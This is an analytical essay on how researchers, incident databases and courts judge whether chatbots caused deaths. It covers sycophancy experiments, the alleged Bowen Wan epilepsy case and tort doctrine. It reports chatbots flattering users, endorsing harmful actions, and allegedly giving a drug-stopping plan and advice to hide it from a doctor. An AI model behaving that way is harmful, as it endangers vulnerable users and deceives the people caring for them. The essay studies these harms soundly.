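Confounding can also hide a danger. In a lawsuit that Tian and Pearl invented, a man has died after taking a drug. The manufacturer cites an experiment in which 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests a probability of only 2/16 that the drug caused his death. But among patients who decided for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who did not, for a total of 30 deaths. If none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died, at the experiment's rate of 14 in 1,000. The 28 who died without taking it account for all of those deaths, so the two who died after taking it would otherwise have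 survived. The probability that the drug caused the man's death is therefore (30 − 28)/2 = 1. The numbers are contrived, but they show how a trial can mislead when the people who choose a product differ from the people in the trial.

Making the same correction for chatbots would require a trial that counted deaths. Researchers would need about four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a death rate of 3 in 100,000 from one of 2 in 100,000.

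Most studies instead measure loneliness or well-being, which may be a cause of chatbot use rather than an effect. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so someone having a bad month might have chatted more because of it, as Adam may have done when his messages increased. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but every group used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison.

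*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Surveying people twice helps establish what came first, but an event between the surveys, such as a divorce, could still have both increased someone's chatbot use and made them unhappy. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't show what happened to those who left.

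Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* objects more broadly that suicide has many causes and that experts predict it badly. It mentions a literature review which found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. The article concludes that lawyers have no basis for claiming that someone's hopelessness would have lifted without the chatbot.

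Any claim about what would have happened without the chatbot is a prediction, and a confident one deserves distrust whichever side makes it. That includes a developer's claim that the user would have died anyway. Techdirt retells the story of a woman whose crisis came on within one evening and who survived because somebody interrupted her. If an interruption can save a person, what the person reads in those hours may matter too.

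### Experiments on what chatbots do to users

The best evidence that flattering replies change people's judgment comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum's users had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, including deception and self-harm, in another set of 6,560 statements.

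In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. People who talked with the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to return to it. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in somebody else's quarrel, and the effects were larger. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not make it less persuasive.

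These results support general causation for one link in the chain, that validating replies can make users more convinced they are right. They are weaker evidence about harm, because participants had a single conversation about an ordinary quarrel. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with critical ones and had no neutral version, since readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The experiments give more support to a family's claim that the chatbot should have challenged their relative than to a claim that their relative should never have had a chatbot.

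Trials of longer use have found smaller effects or none. Of these, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closest to comparing a chatbot with no chatbot. In that trial, 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI for either two weeks or one day, and the longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. But 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and everyone had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

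In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. Chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, but not after three. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one experiment in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and another in which texting daily with a chatbot helped less than texting with a human peer.

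*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) is more relevant to complaints about design, because it compared an AI that sought a relationship with the user with one that avoided doing so. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points. After a month, the estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

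A developer might cite that result in court, but a trial like this can show that a design is harmless to most people while leaving open whether it badly harms a few. If one user in 10,000 got worse by three standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.0003 standard deviations.

Delusions are harder to study by experiment, since no ethics board would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that confirms paranoid beliefs. Clinicians have to rely on patients who are already ill. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night before anyone notices a delusion, so heavy use may be an early symptom. It helps to know whether relatives saw signs of illness before the heavy use began, and whether the delusion took its content from the chatbot's replies. Recovery after the patient stops using the chatbot is also evidence,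 though weak if the patient started medication the same week.

### Logs, timing and clinical scales

Unlike a randomized trial, a chat log is evidence about the particular person in the case. It may be better evidence of that person's state of mind than a doctor's notes, since people may tell a chatbot what they deny to a psychiatrist. A complete log shows who first raised an idea and whether the user later repeated the chatbot's words. The most informative passages are those where an undecided user asked the chatbot what to do and then did what it suggested.

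A chat log contains only what the user typed and the chatbot wrote. A quarrel at home or a friend's phone call does not appear in it unless the user mentions it. Users also test chatbots, make up stories and disguise what they want, as OpenAI says Adam did.

It is easy to overrate the fact that a harm came soon after a chatbot's reply. If someone writes to a chatbot every day, any harm will come within a day of some reply, whether or not the replies contributed to it. Timing is more informative when the chatbot changed for reasons unrelated to the user. If OpenAI loosened its rules on a certain day in February 2025, as the Raines allege, it could compare thousands of users in crisis just before that day with similar users just after it. Only OpenAI has the data for this comparison, which would avoid much of the confounding because users did not choose the date.

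Experts can read the log and give an opinion, but if they know the outcome, they will tend to think it was foreseeable. A better procedure would be to give psychiatrists the log up to a certain date, without telling them the outcome, and ask them to estimate the person's risk. Half of them would see the chatbot's replies and half would not. The difference between the two groups' estimates would show how much the replies mattered in the psychiatrists' judgment. This would still be only a judgment, and psychiatrists are bad at predicting suicide.

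Doctors have a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug. Many use the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions from 1981. The score goes up if the illness followed the drug, eased when the patient stopped taking it, came back when the patient took it again, or got worse at higher doses. It goes down if something else could have caused the illness. A total of 9 or more means the drug was a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

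Suppose we use the scale to assess a death that followed months of conversation with a chatbot. We add 2 points because the death came after the exposure and 1 because there is objective evidence that it happened. If other causes could have produced the death on their own, we subtract 1, and the total of 2 means "possible". If they could not have, we add 2, and the total of 5 means "probable". Most of the other questions can't be answered once the person has died, so the result depends on whether other causes could have produced the death, which is what the family and the company disagree about.

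The scale suits delusions better, because a living patient can stop using the chatbot and improve. Its question about dose is still misleading, since a doctor usually sets the dose of a drug, but users decide how much they chat and may chat more because they are getting worse.

### Rerunning the conversation

Engineers can test part of a but-for claim by replaying the conversation up to the disputed reply many times, with a changed model or with the missing safeguard added. They need the original model, the company's instructions to it and any information it had stored about the user, so a family's experts depend on the company's cooperation.

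Rerunning a conversation is most conclusive when it rules out a cause. If the chatbot gives the same harmful reply almost every time with the missing safeguard in place, the safeguard's absence probably made no difference to that reply. We can conclude this without knowing anything about the user.

If the reply does change, we learn what the system would have said but not what the user would have done. Suppose that the safeguard produces a refusal in 900 of 1,000 reruns, and that a refusal would have changed the user's decision with probability d. The safeguard would then have changed the decision with probability 0.9 × d. If d could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, that probability is between 0.09 and 0.72. More reruns would make the 0.9 more precise but would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty is about d.

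Rerunning a whole conversation gives weaker evidence, because the user's next message was a response to the original reply. If we put that message after a refusal, we create a conversation nobody would have had. Engineers can ask another language model to play the user, but if the simulated user gives up after one refusal, this is poor evidence that a desperate person would have given up too.

### The death of Bowen Wan

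*Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu filed against OpenAI and Altman in October 2026. Their daughter, Bowen Wan, was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. Amazon was eliminating her role, and she wanted to be more fluent in job interviews, but she believed that her anti-seizure drug, lamotrigine, affected her speech. Her parents allege that GPT-4o produced a plan, beginning on January 16, to reduce her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan at a January 29 appointment and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about February 12. No court has ruled on the allegations.

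The physical link between stopping the drug and her death is fairly well understood. The drug's label warns that stopping it abruptly may increase seizures in people with epilepsy. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the complaint reports that her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of the drug per millilitre, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14. If stopping the drug had multiplied her risk of such a death by five (an invented figure), the probability of necessity would be at least 4/5.

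Even here, it is not certain that the chatbot made the difference. 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* investigation, says that drugs had stopped controlling the woman's epilepsy and that she sometimes had several seizures in a day. She was therefore at risk even while taking medication. The speed of the reduction may not have been the problem either, since the label specifies at least two weeks and the alleged plan took longer. The parents' stronger objection is that a woman with severe epilepsy stopped her medication without her doctor's knowledge.

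The link between the advice and her decision is much less certain. She had her own reasons for wanting to stop, and might have done so without a plan from ChatGPT. But when she worried earlier that an antidepressant was affecting her thinking, she had ChatGPT help her write to her doctor about changing it. The doctor agreed to a change but thought the dose she proposed was too low. If she was willing to consult a doctor then, she might have done so again in January if ChatGPT had told her to.

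She also relied heavily on ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. The *New York Times* obtained the complete log of more than 270,000 messages. In the log, according to 凤凰网, she asked after stopping the drug whether she should start again and go more slowly, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day.

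Somebody who asks that question has probably not made up her mind, so this reply may have influenced her more than the original plan did. But the reply came later, when restarting the drug might not have protected her in time. Never stopping the drug would have protected her better, but we know less about whether she would have stopped without the original plan.

Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that she would have lived if she had kept taking the drug, and a 0.5 probability that she would have kept taking it if ChatGPT had told her to see her doctor first. If the advice affected her survival only through that decision, and the two probabilities are independent, different advice would have saved her with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Better medical evidence could raise this to 0.5 at most. A rerun with a safer model could not raise the probability that she would have kept taking the drug,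 which already assumes the safer reply.

The alleged advice to hide the plan is a separate possible cause. An epilepsy specialist who learned that a patient like Wan was stopping her medication would almost certainly have objected. It is harder to predict whether Wan would have told her doctor without that advice, and then listened.

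## How incident databases and reporting rules record causes

Somebody has usually entered the death in a database of AI incidents long before a court weighs evidence of this kind. An editor or a piece of software picks a code from a short list, and when researchers and regulators then count the entries, that code can be mistaken for a finding. Most of the forms include questions about causes, but the wording varies, so the answers for the same death can differ.

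### The wording of each scheme

The AI Incident Database, a public archive, held more than 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated". A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was not the main cause. Editors are supposed to ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system.

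This is a but-for test, usefully loosened to include harms that would otherwise have happened in a different way. If a user would have found the same validation on a forum, the harm would still have occurred, but arguably not in the same way, so an editor can record the chatbot's reply. The word "alleged" is in the wrong place for lawsuits, though. In the Raine case, the dispute is over ChatGPT's role, not whether Adam Raine died. His parents allege that ChatGPT had a part in his death, and OpenAI denies it. Editors address this by putting "allegedly" in the titles and descriptions of their records.

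Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a stricter definition. As the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* summarizes it, an entity must have experienced harm that "can be directly linked" to the behavior of an AI system, and some incidents in the database do not qualify. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* also separates tangible from intangible harm, because data on tangible harm are more consistent. A death is tangible but a chatbot's influence on someone's state of mind is not, so in chatbot cases the inconsistency is likely to be in data on the link to the AI system.

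The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, build a form with 29 questions on this definition. Seven are mandatory, including one about how the AI system is related to the incident. Reporters can tick several answers:

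| Involvement | Options |
|---|---|
| Direct | Direct cause; contributing factor; failure to act |
| Indirect | Overreliance or intentional misuse; human error; failure to comply with the law |

The causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository classifies risks by the entity that causes them (human, AI or unclear), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database uses software to apply this taxonomy to its own records.

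The definition of a serious incident in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 resembles the OECD's. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health or certain other harms. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 treats harm as indirect when it comes about through a person's decision, such as when a doctor relies on an AI system's mistaken reading of a scan.

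Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities as soon as they have established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. After a death, a suspected link is enough and the limit is 10 days. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, since that category covers particular uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 55, however, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

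### Three deaths, coded

The next table codes the Raine, Adams and Wan cases under each scheme. Entries marked † apply a scheme's wording to the case, and the others come from the databases' own records. The AI Act row shows how the Act would apply if the deaths had happened in the EU.

| Scheme and question | Raine | Adams | Wan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: is an AI system implicated? | Yes | Yes | Yes† |
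| AI Incident Database: who deployed it? | OpenAI | Soelberg | OpenAI, Wan or both† |
| CSET: is the harm directly linked to the AI? | Only if a link through a choice is direct† | Only if a link through a choice is direct† | Only if a link through a choice is direct† |
| OECD monitor: how did the AI contribute? | Directly | Indirectly | Either† |
| OECD framework: what type of link? | Contributing factor, failure to act or misuse† | Contributing factor or overreliance† | Direct cause, contributing factor or overreliance† |
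| MIT: main cause | AI | AI | AI or human† |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional† |
| MIT: timing | After deployment | After deployment | After deployment† |
| EU AI Act: serious incident? | Yes, if the replies were a cause† | Yes, if the replies were a cause† | Yes, if the replies were a cause† |

Adam Raine and Stein-Erik Soelberg both had long conversations with ChatGPT, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) names OpenAI as the deployer in Adam's case, while its *Incident 1204* names Soelberg. The Raine record also lists ChatGPT itself as one of the developers. Both choices of deployer fit the guide, which defines a deployer as anyone who operated, authorized or intentionally used the system. But a search for incidents in which OpenAI was the deployer will return Adam's death and not Suzanne Adams's. Adam's age doesn't explain the difference, because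 the database's page on *chatgpt users* lists users as deployers in a case where a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon died by suicide.

The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports and uses AI to classify them, also treats these two cases differently. Its entry *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) calls ChatGPT's contribution direct because it provided information. Its entry *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) says the chatbot "contributed indirectly" by affirming paranoid beliefs. Perhaps the software classifies providing information as direct and influencing beliefs as indirect. If so, the labels are a poor guide to whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot, because someone who has already decided to act can often find the information elsewhere, whereas a false belief may be a person's whole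 reason for acting.

The harm to Wan could be recorded as direct or indirect. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026) describes unsafe advice that allegedly "directly contributed" to a young man's death. The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) calls the harm to a man who put off seeing a doctor "indirect". Both men relied on bad medical advice, but the first case involved an action and the second an omission. Wan's case allegedly involved both, since she stopped taking her drug and didn't tell her doctor.

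CSET's definition excludes all three deaths if a person's choice makes a causal link indirect, and may include all three if it doesn't. The OECD framework allows several classifications of each death because its categories overlap. Its example of overreliance is a doctor who accepts an AI tool's wrong treatment suggestion, but that suggestion is also an erroneous output, which the framework lists under "direct cause". Reporters may tick both, so the overlap matters little for a single record, but it makes totals for "direct" and "indirect" incidents almost meaningless.

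### A main cause without a reason

The main-cause field is the most misleading one in the table. In both the Raine and the Adams records, software filled it in with "AI". Choosing one cause in this way is causal selection, but the record does not list the other candidates or explain why AI was chosen over them. The alternative, "human", would be no better, since it covers Adam, his relatives and Sam Altman alike. OpenAI's decisions are especially easy to overlook, because they are human decisions about an AI system. The timing field also obscures them, since "after deployment" leaves out the allegation that OpenAI rushed its testing before the launch.

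The choice of main cause can also determine the code for intent. If ChatGPT was the main cause of Suzanne Adams's death, "unintentional" seems right. If a human was, the obvious candidate is Soelberg, who killed her intentionally. Someone who changed the code for the main cause would probably have to change the code for intent too, and the statistics would then count the killing in a different category even though the facts were the same.

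Part of the problem is that this taxonomy does not suit the database's use of it. The field records which entity a source presents as the main cause of the *risk*, which is a general tendency, but a record of a death should identify what actually caused that death. Because the field records what a source presents as the cause, the code also reflects how journalists told the story.

An older CSET form in the AI Incident Database had room for up to three responsible parties, defined as those with "operational control" over the system or over the people who controlled it. Allowing three parties is better than allowing one, and operational control is a role that an outsider can check. But the definition leaves out anyone who contributed without controlling the system. In the Raine case, a coder would still have to decide whether a 16-year-old who typed the messages had control of ChatGPT.

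### "Indirectly"

Suppose a chatbot recommends a restaurant and a bus hits the user on the way there. Taken literally, the OECD's definition makes this an AI incident, because the use of an AI system indirectly led to an injury. The injury also passes a but-for test. Atherton and McGregor can exclude it because they require the AI system to have played an important role, but the OECD's wording has no such limit. A definition could exclude such cases by requiring a more robust causal link, since the one between the recommendation and the accident is extremely fragile.

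The broad wording "directly or indirectly" works well for deciding what to report. Most chatbot harms come about through somebody's decision, so a rule limited to direct harm would let companies leave out nearly all of them. But the wording becomes a problem when someone later reads the resulting count as the number of harms that AI caused.

### Misuse and malfunction

The OECD framework defines a direct cause as the primary reason for an incident "due to a malfunction or erroneous output". It classes misuse, overreliance and user error as indirect involvement. A reporter who accepts OpenAI's description of Adam's conduct as misuse would therefore record an indirect link, even though that description concerns his choices and does not show how the chatbot's replies affected him. The framework describes overreliance as "disregarding proper oversight", which fits a doctor using a diagnostic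 tool but not a teenager in crisis, who had no oversight role.

The split also has no obvious place for a product that works as its maker intended. The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately gave ChatGPT the warmth and flattery that drew Adam in. If that is true, nothing malfunctioned, and "developer error" doesn't fit well either, because it covers mistakes that lead to unintended outcomes. A reporter could tick "contributing factor" or write something under "other", but the design decision would then be hard to find in the data.

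Atherton and McGregor handle this better. They treat any harmful output that goes against "the intended task or reasonable expectations" as a failure, so a chatbot can fail by doing what its designers wanted. They define misuse as intentionally using AI to cause or facilitate harm, and an incident can be both. On these definitions, Soelberg did not misuse ChatGPT when he asked it about his suspicions, since he seems to have wanted the truth. The Florida State gunman would have misused it if he asked his questions to plan the attack, and ChatGPT's answers could also be a failure.

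Incident databases and reporting rules record omissions less well than misuse. The OECD's "failure to act" covers an AI system that did not detect or respond to something it was expected to handle. It would include software that missed a dangerous conversation, but not the omission that matters in the Tumbler Ridge case, where a company's software flagged the conversation and its employees then decided not to alert the police.

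### Do coders agree?

Neither database appears to have published figures on how often two coders give the same incident the same causal code. The OECD monitor allows a rough check of consistency, because its software generates a separate explanation for each news article. In November 2025, four regional Japanese newspapers ran stories under almost identical headlines about OpenAI's argument that Adam had misused ChatGPT. For three of them, the generated explanation was that the chatbot had directly led or contributed to his death. For the fourth, it was that the chatbot had done so "directly or indirectly". The software classified an article from the Japanese news agency Jiji about the same court filing differently, as "complementary information", on the grounds that the article did not establish that ChatGPT had caused anything.

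The Jiji label seems the most accurate of the five. For two of the newspapers, the software wrote that the lawsuit and the events described "confirm" ChatGPT's role in the death, but a lawsuit cannot confirm that. The monitor also grouped an article about Christmas advertising with the reports on Adam.

The software's explanations for the Adams killing vary even more. Some describe ChatGPT's contribution as direct, others as indirect, and one refers to an "indirect but pivotal role" and then a "direct link". Sensational headlines do not fully explain the differences, because the software called the contribution direct for two Turkish articles whose headlines accused ChatGPT of inciting murder, but indirect for a British one that called the killing the "first AI murder". These examples come from one automated system, so they are weak evidence of how much trained people would agree.

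Coders also have trouble with simpler questions. The older CSET form asked them whether an incident had caused harm or had been a near miss, and they marked 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. If coders often can't tell this from news reports, they can hardly work out from the same reports what would have happened without the AI.

### What the press leaves out

Both databases depend on public reports, and the OECD's monitor was set up to choose news outlets partly by their web traffic. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language stories are probably overrepresented. They also warn against treating incident counts as safety rates. CSET's older chart shows Google as a responsible party in 19 incidents and Tesla in 5, but we can't infer whose products are safer unless we know how many people use each company's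 products and how closely journalists watch them.

News coverage also affects which causes we hear about. A death is much more likely to reach a newspaper if the family finds the chat log and a lawyer thinks it looks bad for the company. Deaths where the log was harmless or nobody looked are left out, as are cases where a chatbot persuaded someone to call for help. The recorded deaths will therefore look more clearly caused by chatbots than a random sample of deaths among users would, and we cannot use them to estimate what share of such deaths chatbots cause.

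Repeated coverage can inflate the count too. Adam's death appears in at least two more of the monitor's records, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) and *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026). The second is about his mother's campaign for new laws. The AI Incident Database avoids this by attaching later news to the original record.

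### A better record

A better form would let the reporter list several candidate causes and name the contrast for each. It would also separate two kinds of evidence that most schemes run together, evidence that an event happened and evidence that it made a difference. A chat log can settle the first and leave the second wide open. This is how part of a record of Bowen Wan's death might look:

| Candidate cause | Contrast | Did it happen? | Did it make the difference? |
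|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's plan for stopping the drug | Advice to see her doctor first | Alleged; the log can settle it | Unclear, since she had her own reasons to stop |
| ChatGPT's advice not to tell her doctor | No such advice | Alleged; the log can settle it | Unclear, since she might have kept quiet anyway |
| ChatGPT's advice to stay at zero | Advice to restart the drug | Reported from the log | Doubtful, since it may have come too late |
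| Her decision to stop the drug | Continuing to take it | Yes; a blood test supports it | Probably, though she had seizures while taking it |
| Omission: no safeguard stopped the plan | A rule that refers such requests to a doctor | Only OpenAI knows what rules applied | Not examined; reruns could test part of it |

The form has no field for the main cause. Anyone who wants to name one can choose it from the table, but must explain the choice.

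Responsibility gets its own field, with space for each party's duties, what it knew at the time, and any finding by a court or regulator. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the parents' allegations that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license, and that the drug was keeping their daughter alive. Proving one allegation would not prove the other, so they should be recorded separately. The first is about a rule and belongs under responsibility. The second is about what would have happened if she had kept taking the drug, and belongs in the table.

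Recording causes this way takes time. Atherton and McGregor ask editors for a description of about 500 characters and supply a "60-Second Check", which suggests they expect editors to have little time for each incident. If the causal table took three hours per incident and a database received 600 incidents a year, filling it in would take 1,800 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. Bereaved parents should not have to specify a contrast, and requiring companies and victims to fill in the table themselves would make them less likely to report anything.

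### Association first, causes later

To save effort, an incident database can at first record only that a harm followed the use of a chatbot, leaving the cause to be investigated later. Drug regulators already let doctors report that a patient fell ill after taking a drug without showing that the drug was to blame. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) takes a similar approach, defining incidents as events that led to real-world harm or could have. The uses it lists for reports include spotting new risks, for which an association may be enough, and evaluating safeguards, which requires knowing whether a safeguard would have changed the outcome.

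A database that required only an association between a chatbot and a harm would include too many cases. If a chatbot has 500 million users and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, 50,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them. A sensible filter is to require that the conversation had something to do with the harm. An editor or a company can check that in the log without guessing what the user would otherwise have done.

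The subject of the conversation would also be a better trigger for a legal duty to report than the causal link in the AI Act. Article 73 leaves the company to judge whether its own product probably caused a harm, and the company has an incentive to find the evidence inconclusive. The threshold is lower for deaths, but the company must still suspect that its product caused the death. A duty based on the subject of the conversation would leave less room for argument. The company would also have to report some conversations in which its chatbot behaved well, which would be useful for comparison. However, more private conversations would reach the authorities, so a first report should contain a summary and not the log.

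The serious objection to recording associations early is that nobody may ever come back to check them. Provisional entries then get counted in statistics, and readers mistake the associations for causes. Each record should begin with its causal status marked "not examined", and only an investigation, not another news story, should change that status. Databases could limit the full table to deaths and other grave harms, and have only people with access to the conversation log fill it in. Once an incident is first reported, the company should also have to preserve that log, the version of the model and the instructions it was running on, since nobody can rerun the conversation later without them.

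## How the law decides who caused the harm

A court has to reach a verdict even when the cause of a harm is uncertain. In civil cases in the United States and England, claimants usually have to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. American courts ask separately whether the conduct actually contributed to the harm (factual cause) and whether its connection to the harm is close enough to justify liability (proximate cause).

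### Factual cause

Most courts begin by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the conduct, which is called the but-for test. In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, jurors decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. They usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Jurors therefore usually still apply the but-for test, although the term "substantial factor" suggests that they should weigh how big each cause was.

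California's courts make an exception to the but-for test in cases of overdetermination, where two forces were both at work and each was enough to cause the harm. If a chatbot and an acquaintance both urge someone towards a harmful act, and either's urging would have been enough, each can be a substantial factor in the harm. The NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test gives the same result.

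Preemption is a harder case because the forum in reserve was never at work, so the exception does not obviously cover it. A literal reading of the instruction would free the developer from liability. The commentary in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, avoids this result by treating the act that took effect first as the cause. A court can also describe the harm more precisely, by treating a death in April as a different harm from a death in August.

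The bigger problem for families is that they must prove causation is "more probable than not", which means a probability above 0.5. In the illustrative figures for Bowen Wan's death, different advice would have had a 0.45 probability of saving her, or 0.5 at most with better medical evidence. Her parents would lose either way. Some states soften this rule for medical malpractice by compensating patients for a lost chance of survival. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court let a claim proceed over a late diagnosis that had cut a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. Wan lived in Washington, but courts developed this exception for doctors and would have to decide whether to extend it to a chatbot.

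### Proximate and superseding causes

Liability requires proximate cause as well as factual cause. Without this requirement, a chatbot's developer might have to pay when a bus hits someone on the way to a restaurant that the chatbot recommended. One common approach limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In the *Restatement*'s example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, not because it was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

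This rule can help a family suing over a suicide. If releasing a chatbot that validates suicidal thoughts is careless, that is mainly because a user might act on those thoughts, so a suicide is exactly the kind of harm that care should have prevented.

Defendants more often argue that the harm is too remote. In *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint* (2024), school districts sued social media companies over the costs of dealing with the platforms' effects on students. The companies argued that these costs were too far removed from their conduct, but a federal judge in California let most of the claims go forward. A user's own death seems less remote than a school district's costs, though the user's decision to act raises a separate problem.

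A superseding cause is a later event that ends the earlier wrongdoer's liability. In California, the defendant must prove that one occurred. If the later event is someone else's misconduct, the defendant must show that it was an extraordinary response to the situation, that there was no reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm than would be expected. An act that the defendant should have guarded against does not qualify, such as a burglary at a warehouse that a security firm left unlocked.

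| Legal question | Closest formal idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Factual cause | But-for test; NESS test for overdetermination | Courts require a probability above one half |
| Proximate cause | Robustness of the causal link; degree of blame | Judges also consider policy, such as how far liability would spread |
| Superseding cause | Normality of an intervening choice | An abnormal choice can end liability, not just make earlier causes less prominent |
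| Share of fault | Shapley value | Jurors weigh how badly each party behaved as well as what it caused |

Jurors bring ordinary habits of judgment to court. Experiments found that people see someone as less of a cause of harm when another person broke a rule. Under California's jury instructions, however, a user's rule-breaking should not relieve a developer of responsibility if the developer had good reason to expect it.

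### When suicide ends liability

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision had allegedly become insane as a result and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, so his family could not recover damages for it from the railway. The Court could reach this conclusion even if he would not have died without the collision. It applied the voluntary-act principle even though his alleged insanity meant that his act may not have been voluntary.

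Later courts made exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a careless defendant is liable if the injury they caused produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have resisted it. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable even if the person could have resisted. This resembles the experimental finding that people excuse a manipulated person more when the manipulator acted on purpose. The rule on intended distress doesn't help the Raines much, since they do not accuse OpenAI of wanting to distress Adam.

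The "uncontrollable impulse" standard also fits poorly with long chatbot conversations. Someone who plans their own death over several weeks and writes farewell messages may look calm and in control, even though the planning is part of the crisis. A full chat log could therefore help a family prove that the chatbot's replies had an effect but weaken the family's argument that the user could not resist the impulse.

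Courts make another exception for hospitals and jails that have a duty to protect the people in their care. A duty to prevent suicide would be pointless if the suicide ended the liability. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal 24-year-old had no such duty, because they were not professional therapists. Developers can argue that a chatbot isn't one either. The analogy works best for users like Ben, whom the chatbot merely failed to rescue. The suit against the pastors mostly alleged that they didn't refer the young man to somebody qualified, whereas the Raines also allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and told him to hide a warning sign.

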